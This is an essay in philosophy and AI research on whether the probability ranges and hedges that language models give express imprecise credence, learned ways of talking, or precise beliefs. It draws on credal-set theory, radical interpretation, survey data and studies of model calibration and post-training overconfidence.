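# Probability ranges and hedged language from AI models as evidence of imprecise credence

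## Imprecise credence and how language models state uncertainty

Language models often answer questions about likelihood with a range of probabilities or a vague phrase instead of one number. Such answers seem to fit an old idea in philosophy and statistics that a person's confidence in a claim can be imprecise, spread over many probabilities with no single right one. It is an open question whether a model's ranges are evidence of such a belief or of something more ordinary.

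Suppose someone asks a model whether a young company they have described will still be trading in five years, and the model answers, "somewhere between 30 and 60 percent." A probability doesn't mean much here until "still trading" is defined. Britain's Office for National Statistics counts a business as having survived if it has employment or turnover at any point in the fifth calendar year after the year of its birth (*Five-year business survival rate*, 2025). A company born in 2026 that makes one sale in January 2031 and then closes therefore counts as a survivor.

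### A set of credences

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the orthodox view, a rational believer's credences are all precise, meaning that a single probability function p gives each proposition exactly one number. If p(A) = 0.45, for example, then p(not A) = 0.55. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) objects that this is more exact than anyone's evidence supports. For example, it is hard to see why the right credence that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 would be 0.75 rather than 0.75001.

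The alternative is to represent a state of belief by a set of probability functions, called a credal set. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee, where each function is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents the believer's state. Three functions are enough to give the model's answer about the company.

| Member of the set | Credence in A | Credence in "not A" |
|---|---|---|
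| p₁, which leans on how often young companies close | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| p₂, which weighs both considerations about equally | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| p₃, which leans on this company's full order book | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The lower probability of A is the smallest number that any member gives it, 0.30. The upper probability is the largest, 0.60, and the width is the gap between the two, also 0.30. For "not A" the bounds are 0.40 and 0.70. The two ranges always mirror each other: the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of "not A", here 1 − 0.40. (The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to spread the term "imprecise probability", defined the bounds through prices for bets.)

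The philosopher Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, takes the set to be convex, which means that if two functions belong to it, so does every weighted average of them. Convexity turns the three separate probabilities for A into a range. An even mix of p₁ and p₃ gives A a probability of 0.45, a mix with two thirds of the weight on p₁ gives 0.40, and other mixes give the remaining values between 0.30 and 0.60.

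The range is only a summary of the set, and it leaves a lot out. Let B be the survival of a rival company, and suppose the set runs from a function that gives A 0.30 and B 0.20 to one that gives A 0.60 and B 0.50. Every member then makes A exactly 0.10 more likely than B. If the first function instead gives B 0.50 and the second gives B 0.20, the ranges for A and B stay the same, but some members make A more likely and others make B more likely. So even an honest report of "30 to 60 percent" would give a listener the bounds on A but not the set behind them.

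*Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in some unknown proportion. This evidence shows only that a person's credence that a randomly drawn ball is blue should lie between 0 and 0.7. Some philosophers hold that she may pick any number in that interval, while others find the choice arbitrary and hold that her credence should be the whole interval. If a usually trustworthy friend tells her that the urn holds 30 to 60 blue balls, the interval shrinks to [0.30, 0.60]. If an even more trustworthy friend then convinces her that the first was lying, it returns to roughly [0, 0.70].

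### Unsettled belief and rough measurement

A person who answers with a range may have a precise credence that she can't identify exactly, or she may have no single precise credence. Levi complained that his colleagues kept confusing these two situations.

Levi explains the difference with a black box, an image he took from the statistician I. J. Good. The box contains the believer's actual state of belief. An observer might write down a set of probability functions as guesses about the contents, exactly one of which is correct. The set then represents the observer's ignorance, and the belief itself is a single probability function. Alternatively, the box might contain the whole set. The believer may then use any function in it to calculate an option's expected value, and no further fact singles out one function as her actual belief. Levi called the first case "imprecision" and the second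 "indeterminacy", but "imprecise credence" is now a common name for the second.

Lyon compares a precise credence to a marble and an imprecise one to a cloud. A marble has an exact mass, and any vagueness in a report of it comes from the scales. A cloud has no sharp edge, so even perfect instruments couldn't fully settle its mass. People may report a precise credence vaguely because they introspect poorly, tend to round, or lack time, as when, in Lyon's example, someone has five seconds to state the chance of exactly 425 heads in 1,000 fair tosses. Levi thought an imprecise credence could instead come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant a number.

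Whether a person's credence is imprecise or precise but hidden affects what she may reasonably choose. Levi uses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One choice is between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black. A separate choice is between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. In experiments, many people take red in the first case and black-or-yellow in the second. No single probability function gives both bets the higher expected payoff. Yellow wins $100 under either option in the second case, so black-or-yellow is the better bet only if black is more likely than red, while red is the better bet in the first case only if red is more likely than black. A person with a precise credence, even a hidden one, has therefore made a mistake if she takes both bets. If her credal set covers every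 possible split of the 60 balls, she has made no mistake, because each bet has the highest expected payoff under some probability function in the set.

Lyon points out that a person can have both an unsettled credence and poor access to it. Her "30 to 60 percent" might then be a rough report of a set of probabilities that actually runs from 0.25 to 0.70.

### Ranges for events and intervals for quantities

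A model asked how far apart two towns are might answer "between 200 and 400 km". This is a different kind of statement from the answer about the company, though it looks similar. The numbers are distances, and the true distance probably lies between them.

A believer with fully precise credences can still give an interval like that. Suppose their credences about the distance follow a bell curve centred on 300 km with a standard deviation of 61 km. That one probability function puts about 90 percent of its weight between 200 and 400 km, which is a wide interval. Yet it assigns a single credence, exactly 0.5, to the proposition that the towns are more than 300 km apart.

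The two kinds of answer also differ in how researchers can check them. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99 percent confidence intervals on estimation questions and found that the intervals contained the true value 65 percent of the time on average, so they were much too narrow. Researchers can't check a range for A this way, because the company will either survive or fail, and neither outcome is a number that could fall inside or outside "30 to 60 percent".

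An interval for an unknown quantity is easiest to confuse with an imprecise credence when the quantity is itself a rate. "Between 30 and 60 percent of companies like this one last five years" gives an interval for the survival rate of a class of companies. Someone who spread her confidence evenly over every rate from 0.30 to 0.60, and who knew nothing to set this company apart from the others, would have a precise credence that it will last five years: 0.45, the average of those rates. She could use the model's words, "somewhere between 30 and 60 percent", just as easily as someone with a credal set.

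### How a model produces the answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token in a vast amount of human writing. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters to make that token slightly more likely. Human writing contains many estimates and hedges, and people often round the numbers they give. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) includes this rounding in its account of how people communicate uncertainty.

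The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers people, often by rewarding the replies they prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits techniques from this stage with a growing share of recent gains in capability. Developers also have views on how sure a reply should sound. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user gets dizzy on standing up. It marks the unqualified reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. The approved reply gives the typical cause and suggests seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, or if the user has another condition that could explain it.

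The range a model states also depends on chance. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain that software draws one token at random, weighted by the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose that after "somewhere between" the network gives 0.5 to "30", 0.3 to "40" and 0.2 to "20". Out of ten runs, about five will start the range at 30, three at 40 and two at 20, and further draws will then determine the upper figure. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of drawing "30" from 0.5 to about 0.66, although nothing in the network has changed.

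These probabilities are about words. The 0.5 is the chance that "30" comes next in the sentence, not a credence about the company. Keeling and Street argue that a single report can't directly indicate a model's credence, even if the model has one, because the model randomly samples that report from several possible ones.

A model may volunteer a probability range, or a researcher may ask for one. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask for a lower and an upper probability for each candidate answer to a question. Their prompt describes the lower one as the smallest probability the model considers "plausible" and the upper one as the largest it considers "defensible". If the lower probabilities of all the candidates add up to more than 1, the program asks again. In another method, they collect single numbers from different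 models, or from repeated runs of the same one, and treat the collection as a credal set. This second kind of range needs careful interpretation because the researcher assembles it, and ten runs that give ten different precise numbers would produce a wide range even if no single answer was imprecise.

### Three views of the answer

On the set view, "somewhere between 30 and 60 percent" expresses the model's imprecise credence in A, a credal set with lower and upper probabilities of roughly 0.30 and 0.60. On the learned-talk view, the range is a habit of speech that the model acquired from human text and post-training, and it reveals no credence in A. On the precise view, the model has one credence in A, perhaps 0.45, and the range is a loose report of it.

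Each view makes a claim about what, if anything, underlies the words, and philosophers disagree about what such a claim could mean. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories of belief. Representationalists think a belief is something inside the believer's head. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think that having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that are rational given those beliefs and desires, whatever the internal machinery. Many dispositionalists hold a similar view, since they think a belief is largely a readiness to act in certain ways. Keeling and Street draw a similar distinction for credences, which can be either real mental states that help cause behaviour or constructs that an observer infers from an agent's choices.

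If beliefs are inner states, the three views make different claims about the network. On the set view, some internal state represents the range from 0.30 to 0.60 and helps cause the answer. On the precise view, an internal state represents a single number. On the learned-talk view, whatever produces the range does not function as a credence in A.

Someone who takes beliefs to be patterns in behaviour would ask which description best predicts what the model does across many questions and choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a procedure without committing to the philosophy. They treat a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that each reply reflects only noisily, and they test whether a number inferred from some of a model's replies predicts the others. On this approach, the precise view is right if one number per question is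 enough to predict the model's behaviour, and the set view is right if prediction requires a set of numbers. The learned-talk view is right if the stated ranges bear no stable relation to anything else the model does.

The choice between these theories matters most for the precise view. If beliefs are inner states, a model could have an exact credence of 0.45 in A that never shows in anything it writes or chooses. Interpretationists reject that possibility because, on their view, a number that made no difference to any actual or possible answer or bet would not be a credence.

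## The view that a stated range expresses a set of credences

Defending the set view requires arguing both that limited evidence calls for a set of credences and that a system trained to produce text can have such a set.

### Two coins and one half

A person has tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. She has never tossed a second coin, and she knows only that it may be biased to any degree in either direction. If asked how likely each coin is to land heads next, she will probably say 0.5 for both. Philosophers call her attitude to the tested coin indifference, because she has good evidence that heads and tails are equally likely. She is ignorant about the untested coin, since she merely lacks a reason to favour either side.

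The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much there is) and its specificity (how narrowly it pins down the answer). The evidence is balanced for both coins, but for the untested coin it has almost no weight and is very unspecific. The philosopher James Joyce bases his defence of imprecise credence on specificity. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga quotes and rejects Joyce's 2005 claim that such credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Levi even allowed "maximally indeterminate" judgments, which for the untested coin would mean a range from 0 to 1.

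A defender of precise credence can reply that a probability function contains more than a number for the next toss, and that the rest of it can distinguish the two coins. Suppose the person starts by spreading her credence evenly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1. Ten heads in a row from the untested coin would raise her credence in another head from 0.5 to 11/12, or about 0.92. Ten more heads from the tested coin would raise her credence for that coin only to about 0.505.

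A single function can therefore separate ignorance from indifference, even though a single number can't. But the even spread includes opinions she has no evidence for. It gives a credence of only 0.1 to the proposition that the untested coin's chance of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so she would be 90 percent confident that the coin is noticeably unfair. It also gives exactly one third to the proposition that the next two tosses both land heads. Other symmetrical spreads give these propositions different credences while still giving one half to heads on the next toss, and nothing she knows favours one spread over another.

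A credal set can include many of these spreads at once. Walley worked out a model of this kind for repeated trials. After n tosses with k heads, the lower probability of heads is k/(n + s) and the upper probability is (k + s)/(n + s), where s is a fixed number that reflects how cautious the believer is. With s = 2, the model gives these ranges:

| Evidence | Lower probability of heads | Upper probability of heads | Width |
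|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 tosses, 5 heads | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 tosses, 500 heads | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.002 |

The midpoint is one half in every row, and the width reflects the amount of evidence. The evidence still doesn't determine the choice of s, so the model reduces the arbitrariness but doesn't remove it.

Ignorance and indifference can also lead to different choices when one option is slightly improved. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan as saying that an indifferent person has determined that two options are equally good, while an undecided person has determined no such thing. Suppose someone may choose between $100 if the tested coin lands heads and $100 if the untested coin does. If her credence is exactly 0.5 for both, raising the second prize to $101 makes her prefer the second bet, which is now worth $50.50 to her, while the first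 is worth $50. If her credences for the untested coin run from 0.05 to 0.95, the second bet is worth anything from $5.05 to $95.95, so the extra dollar doesn't determine which bet she should prefer.

A researcher who tried this on a language model would need a control, because random sampling could hide a preference for an extra dollar. If the model usually chose the option with the extra dollar when both coins were well tested, but not when one was untested, random sampling would be a poor explanation for the difference.

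Yang and colleagues apply the distinction to language models with the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. If a model gives England and Wales equal probabilities, the numbers alone don't show whether it finds the two answers equally plausible or lacks the information to prefer either.

### Interpreting a system that gives ranges

Joyce and Levi describe what a rational believer should do with unspecific evidence. It doesn't follow that a language model is a believer of that kind. Interpretationism could connect their accounts to language models, because it ties belief to behaviour.

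The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in situations that never arise. Lewis asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. Three of his six principles bear directly on ranges. Under Charity, the observer should credit Karl with the beliefs he ought to have, given his evidence and training. Under Rationalization, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under Manifestation, his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.

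In the earlier example, a model gave a young company a 30 to 60 percent chance of surviving five years. Manifestation favours taking this answer at face value unless there is special reason to suspect deception. Charity does too, if the evidence about the company is unspecific and Joyce is right that such evidence calls for imprecise credences. Rationalization depends on what else the model does. If it recommends a loan to the company when the terms would be good even at 30 percent, advises against one when they would be bad even at 60 percent, and otherwise asks to see the accounts, then a set of credences makes sense of all this behaviour.

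Lewis gave each of Karl's beliefs a single degree, so the argument has to extend his method. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggests that if several interpretations tie for best and conflict with one another, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict, and that one option is to credit him only with what the interpretations agree on. Suppose several probability functions make equally good sense of the model's behaviour, and they give the company's survival credences ranging from 0.30 to 0.60. They agree that the probability of survival is at least 0.30 and at most 0.60, and they may also agree that this company is more likely to survive than its rival, but they agree on no exact number. A credal set represents this pattern of agreement and disagreement. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, compares credal sets to a theory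 of vague language on which a statement is determinately true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise.

A tie between probability functions counts as imprecision only if it would remain given all the facts. Lewis's observer knows everything Karl would say and do, whereas a researcher may have a few dozen replies, and many probability functions will fit those equally well just because there are so few. It also matters whose beliefs the observer is interpreting. Smolin and Wilder note that researchers have variously attributed beliefs to a base model, a single running instance, and a persona the model adopts. If a cautious persona consistently treats the company's survival as 0.30 likely and an optimistic one treats it as 0.60 likely, an interpretation of the base model might well yield a range, although neither persona has an imprecise credence.

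Smolin and Wilder also quote a definition from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". This test is demanding for the set view because, on Levi's account, an agent with a credal set may choose any option that is best under at least one member, so a set usually rules out fewer choices than a single credence does. The set of all probability functions rules out almost no choices, so it predicts almost nothing. A narrower set is the better hypothesis only if the model's choices are firm where all the members agree on the best option and unsettled where they disagree.

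Smolin and Wilder's own results are some evidence against the set view. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the outcomes of social science experiments. For highly capable models, they could infer a single hidden number per case from some of the replies and use it to order the remaining replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Allowing a second hidden number, which a range would need, made no detectable improvement. However, their prompts asked for single probabilities, ratings, choices among probability bands and yes-or-no decisions, never for a lower and an upper probability. And if the evidence was about equally specific in every case, the ranges would have had nearly the same width, so a second number would have added little.

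Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe another condition on interpretation, which Dennett adds to keep thermometers from counting as believers. It requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. A program that printed "30 to 60 percent" in reply to every question would fail this condition, because its one line of code would explain everything it did.

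### Four standards for a belief, applied to a range

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal what a model believes. Researchers can offer a model bets, but it can't receive the winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the network for a representation of truth or confidence and judging any candidate by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which it can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote these standards for plain beliefs and single credences, and some are harder to apply to ranges.

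Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein measure accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only reporting one's actual credence gives the best expected score. One example is the Brier score. In their version, someone who reports x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.45 expects about $0.75 from reporting 0.45 but only $0.73 from reporting 0.60.

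Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on an impossibility theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A researcher could still gather all the claims to which a model assigned "30 to 60 percent" and check whether the share that were true fell within that range. But a model that always said "0 to 100 percent" would pass this test, so the researcher would also have to require narrow ranges where the evidence is good, such as a range with both ends close to 100 percent for "Paris is the capital of France."

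Accuracy isn't enough even for ordinary beliefs. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method for reading beliefs off a network's internal activity. It was more than 80 percent accurate on one set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent once they added sentences containing "not". This is one reason they also require coherence, meaning that credences should obey the laws of probability and stay the same when someone rewords a question.

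Ranges have their own coherence rules. Suppose the model gives the company a 20 to 35 percent chance of closing within two years and a 15 to 40 percent chance of closing in the three years after that. Its range for closing within five years must start no lower than 35 percent and end no higher than 75 percent. A range of 40 to 70 percent fits, and it also matches the 30 to 60 percent range for survival. A model that had only learned which ranges sound reasonable might often break these rules, particularly if asked the questions in separate conversations. Following them wouldn't prove that the model has a credal set, since Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many structures other than belief are coherent.

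Uniformity means that one decoding method should work across subjects. For ranges, the same method should recover both ends whether the question is about companies, diseases or football, and a width of 0.30 should reflect a similar shortage of evidence in each. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement partly practical. A model that represented uncertainty differently in every field might still track the truth, but researchers would struggle to read its beliefs.

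The most telling standard for a range is use, which requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output. Ranges of 44 to 46 percent and 30 to 60 percent both have a midpoint of 45 percent. If the model gives the same advice, asks the same questions and makes the same choices in both cases, a single credence of 0.45 explains everything except the wording of the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein describe experiments in which researchers alter a candidate representation inside the network and see whether the model's performance gets worse. The equivalent for a range would be to alter the width while keeping the midpoint fixed. If the model then became more or less willing to commit itself, that would be good evidence that the range expresses a set of credences.

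### What survey researchers found when people gave ranges

Economists have faced a similar problem with people, who tend to answer survey questions about probability in multiples of 5 or 10. Manski and Molinari (2010) suggested that some people round a precise credence for convenience, while others round because they have only partial knowledge. To tell the two apart, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked Americans aged 50 and over about their risk of dementia. They included the questions in the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a large national survey, and analysed answers from 1,255 people with no dementia diagnosis.

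Each person first gave the percent chance that they would develop dementia. The interviewer then asked whether that number was exact or whether they had been "rounding or approximating". Those who had rounded were asked again and told they could give a range if they were uncertain. About 35 percent said that their first number was exact. Another 14 percent had rounded and gave a single number on the second try. Some 47 percent turned out to be imprecise, and nearly all of them gave a range at some stage. Only 6.5 percent had volunteered a range at the start. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and the widest tenth spanned 80 points or more.

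Rounding of the first answer doesn't explain these ranges. Among people who gave a number and then a range, 31 percent gave a number outside their range, and only 11 percent gave its midpoint. But the mismatch could also mean that some people made up their ranges on the spot. The economists treated the later answer as the person's true belief, which they acknowledged was an assumption because they couldn't observe anyone's thinking.

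Better evidence came from asking people to suppose facts they did not know. When asked about the chance of entering a nursing home, 46 percent of respondents were imprecise. The figure fell to 27 percent when they had to suppose that they would never develop dementia, and to 25 percent when they had to suppose that they would. One would expect both drops if ranges reflect missing information. A sceptic could answer that the suppositions pushed people towards certainty, where ranges are rare for other reasons. For example, 73 percent of those who put their own dementia risk at 0 called the figure exact.

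The ranges in the survey may also have mattered to people's plans. Among uninsured people with imprecise credences about dementia, the first number they gave was essentially unrelated to their stated chance of buying long-term care insurance, but people whose upper figure was ten points higher put that chance about one or two points higher. The link is weak and concerns intentions rather than purchases, but there would be no reason to expect it if the ranges were only a way of talking about dementia.

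Giustinelli and colleagues had more evidence than the ranges themselves. They asked directly about rounding, varied the information and looked for a link to another decision, but they still needed an assumption about sincerity. A researcher could run the same checks on a language model. Asking about rounding would be the least useful, because the model's claim that its number was "exact" might be another learned phrase.

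### Whether imitation explains everything

One objection is that people use ranges to express their beliefs, while a model produces ranges because people do. Both sides accept that models learned the phrases from human text, but they disagree about whether that origin prevents a range from expressing a credence.

Herrmann and Levinstein think that arguments of this type confuse the goal of a process with the way a system meets it. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet it produced creatures that track the truth about many things. Likewise, training that rewards accurate prediction of text could produce a network that tracks how strong the evidence is, because writers use wide and narrow ranges in different circumstances. Finding out whether it has done so requires studying the network, not just the training objective.

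People also learn to state ranges by imitation. A trainee doctor may pick up the phrase "between 10 and 20 percent" from senior colleagues before she has much sense of when it applies. Later she says it when the evidence is thin, orders another test because of it, and stops saying it when the results come back. By then the phrase is part of how she handles uncertainty. Lewis's method would credit her with an imprecise credence at that point, since it takes Karl's training into account and doesn't require him to have invented his own way of speaking.

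The strength of this reply depends on the theory of belief behind it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a distinction from the philosopher William Child. On constitutive interpretationism, having a belief consists in fitting the right interpretation, so a habit that guided enough of a model's other behaviour would itself amount to having the set of credences. On the non-constitutive version, having a belief and fitting the right interpretation merely always go together, so such a habit would be a perfect sign of the set. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner representations will want evidence of such a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

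A more extreme form of the objection treats the model as something like a library, which can contain probability ranges without having credences. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that models only transmit what people have written, as a printing press does, and show how even new sentences might inherit their meaning from human originals. But if a user invents a company and describes it in the prompt, no earlier writer has estimated its chances, so the model's range can't be anyone else's opinion of that company. This shows that the model isn't simply copying, but not that it has a credence, because a flexible habit of speech could also produce a suitable range for a new case. For the set view to be right, the range has to affect more than the sentence in which it appears.

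### What the view predicts

If a stated range expresses a credal set, its width should depend on how much evidence the model has and how specific that evidence is. A model told that a coin landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses should give a much narrower range than one told that it landed heads in five of ten, although both midpoints should be near one half. Strong evidence for heads should move the range upwards and narrow it, while news that the records are unreliable should widen it again.

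According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of precise credence think that people fall short of it only because they lack computing power and self-knowledge. Defenders of imprecise credence reply that even a perfect reasoner may need a set of credences when the evidence is poor. If a model's stated range expresses such a set, better models should give narrower ranges where they can extract more from the evidence, but still give wide ones for a coin that nobody has tossed.

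The model's betting prices should also reflect the range. If the model gives the company a 30 to 60 percent chance of survival, it should be willing to pay at most about $0.30 for a bet that returns $1 if the company survives, and to sell that bet for no less than about $0.60.

A model's vaguer language should follow the same pattern. "Probably" indicates roughly where a credence lies, and "it's hard to say" indicates how unsettled it is. A model with a credal set should be ready to say "it's an even chance" about the tested coin and something closer to "I have no idea" about the untested one, even if it answers "50 percent" for both when someone insists on a single number.

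## The view that ranges and hedges are learned ways of talking

When a person says "somewhere between 30 and 60 percent", listeners take her words as a sign of what she thinks, because a state of mind normally produces such words in people. On the learned-talk view, this inference fails for language models, because training on human text could teach a network to produce the phrase in suitable places whether or not anything inside it worked as a credence.

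### A report with another explanation

Keeling and Street apply a debunking argument to models' reports. Such an argument explains the evidence for a claim in a way that would hold even if the claim were false. It doesn't try to show that the claim is false. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may well be at 20 degrees, but someone who learns that the thermometer is stuck loses her reason to think so.

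A person's report of a credence is normally some reason to think she has it. But developers train models to mimic human language, and the mechanisms that produce a model's sentences differ from the ones that let people speak. So the usual link between reporting a credence and having one may be missing. For this reason, Keeling and Street don't rely on models' reports as evidence, though they allow that reports might count as evidence "under the right circumstances", which nobody yet understands well.

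Their conclusion is weaker than the learned-talk view. They find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. They think arguments from models' abilities are more promising. If a model can navigate a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps it has degrees of confidence about where things are. They add that a grasp of statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. A defender of the learned-talk view must also show that habits of speech account for the ranges, including how wide they are and when they appear.

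Keeling and Street also worry about the software that turns the network's probabilities into words. In the earlier example, the network gave 0.5 to "30", 0.3 to "40" and 0.2 to "20" as the start of a range. Under a common method called top-p sampling, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, and draws only from those. With a threshold of 0.4, the software keeps only "30", so every range starts at 30. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps "30" and "40" and draws "30" about 63 percent of the time. A researcher who asked the question 100 times could make the model's answers look perfectly consistent or quite varied by changing the threshold. If the model has a credence, it is presumably stored in the network's parameters, which the threshold doesn't change.

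Temperature creates the same problem. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a top-p threshold of 1, so that the sampled answers follow the network's own probabilities. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers track a credence. Post-training also adjusts those probabilities to increase reward, so a temperature of 1 no longer isolates what the network learned from predicting text.

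A model can also give different probabilities to "yes" depending on whether the question is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" or "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Hedges make these probabilities harder to interpret. If the network gives 0.70 to "yes" and 0.12 to "probably", the 0.12 is the chance of producing the word "probably", which itself conveys how likely the claim is to be true. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two into one credence.

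Keeling and Street note that a person with a particular credence may also report numbers scattered around it. Variation between a model's answers therefore supports the learned-talk view only if rewording the same facts changes the range more than changing the facts does.

### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Showing that a model's probabilities are calibrated is not enough to answer the debunking argument. A speaker is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the claims to which she gives a probability of 70 percent turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", without sharing that individual's beliefs. Similarly, an actor who reads out a meteorologist's forecasts is as well calibrated as the meteorologist,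 whatever the actor believes about the weather.

Lin and colleagues used arithmetic to make this kind of imitation difficult. OpenAI's GPT-3, the model they studied, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so copying human confidence would have made its stated confidence inaccurate. They labelled each of GPT-3's answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions with its success rate on that type of question. They trained the model to produce these labels, then tested it on unfamiliar questions, including some with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

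On the questions with several right answers, the average squared error of the model's confidence was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a baseline that always gave the same number. On multiplication and division, the model did no better than the baseline (0.155 against 0.153). Lin and colleagues think a model calibrated across diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

The experiment is good evidence against the actor explanation, since no human speaker had GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses. It also shows how much of the model's way of expressing confidence was learned. The trained model seemed to give only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. When Lin and colleagues replaced the numbers with five labels, meaningless names worked slightly better than words such as "lowest" and "low". Something in the network tracked how reliable its answers were, but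 the ordinary meaning of "low" didn't help the model express it. The model only had to track one quantity, the chance that its answer was right, so the experiment doesn't show whether the width of a stated range would track anything.

Models can also pick up patterns that carry no useful information. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about Tenits and Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. In one version they added that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like more money. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices. In another study, the models read research summaries about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the summary, the more loss averse the models became, even though the text described it as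 a bias.

These models were copying from the prompt, and their choices didn't involve ranges. They also followed people's taste in currencies less when Yechiam and Tarabeih made doing so more expensive. Still, if a model will adopt a preference just because people seem to have it, it could adopt a human habit of saying "30 to 60 percent" in the same way.

### What post-training rewards

Post-training could make a model's borrowed habit of hedging more disciplined, or it could distort it. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which cites earlier work by Xu and colleagues, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged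 ones, and reward models learn to score those answers higher.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) used multiple-choice exam questions to measure the effect of post-training on six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model before post-training with its finished version in the usual chat format. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but the average gap between the probabilities the models gave to answers and the share of those answers that were right grew from about 6 points to 22.

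They then showed each finished model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. Confidence was on average 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. When the models chose from phrases running from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers, the difference was about 27 points. Verbal confidence therefore changed a lot depending on who seemed to be speaking, even though the evidence stayed the same. Much larger models may be steadier, and the experiment didn't include ranges, but this is the kind of instability we would expect if ranges and hedges are learned ways of talking.

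Developers also judge models by benchmarks, most of which mark answers right or wrong. If a model has a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. A grader who checks only the final answer will also give "probably B" and "B" the same mark. This grading discourages models from declining to answer but does nothing to make "probably" accurate.

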